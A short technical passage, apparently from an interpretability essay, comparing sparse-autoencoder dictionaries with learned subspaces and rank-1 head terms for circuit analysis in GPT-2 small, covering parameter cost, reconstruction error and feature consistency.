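A dictionary adds parameters that singular directions don't need. The autoencoders that Franco, Loughridge and Crovella used for GPT-2 small have 24,576 directions per layer, or about 19 million numbers. But researchers can reuse one dictionary for every task, which spreads its parameters over many circuits, whereas DAS has to learn a new subspace for each new variable. The dictionary can also have many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, and they don't have to be orthogonal,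 which suits a model whose features overlap.

A learned dictionary reconstructs activations only approximately, so the circuit must either include the leftover error as an extra node or describe a replacement model that differs somewhat from the original. A head's rank-1 terms sum exactly to the original weights, so a subspace circuit has no such error until someone removes terms. Franco and colleagues also point to evidence that training a dictionary doesn't always find the same features.

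Sparse features haven't shown a clear advantage so far, either on MIB or in Li and Subramani's preliminary tests of consistency and specificity. Nobody seems to have run the consistency and specificity tests on subspace circuits.
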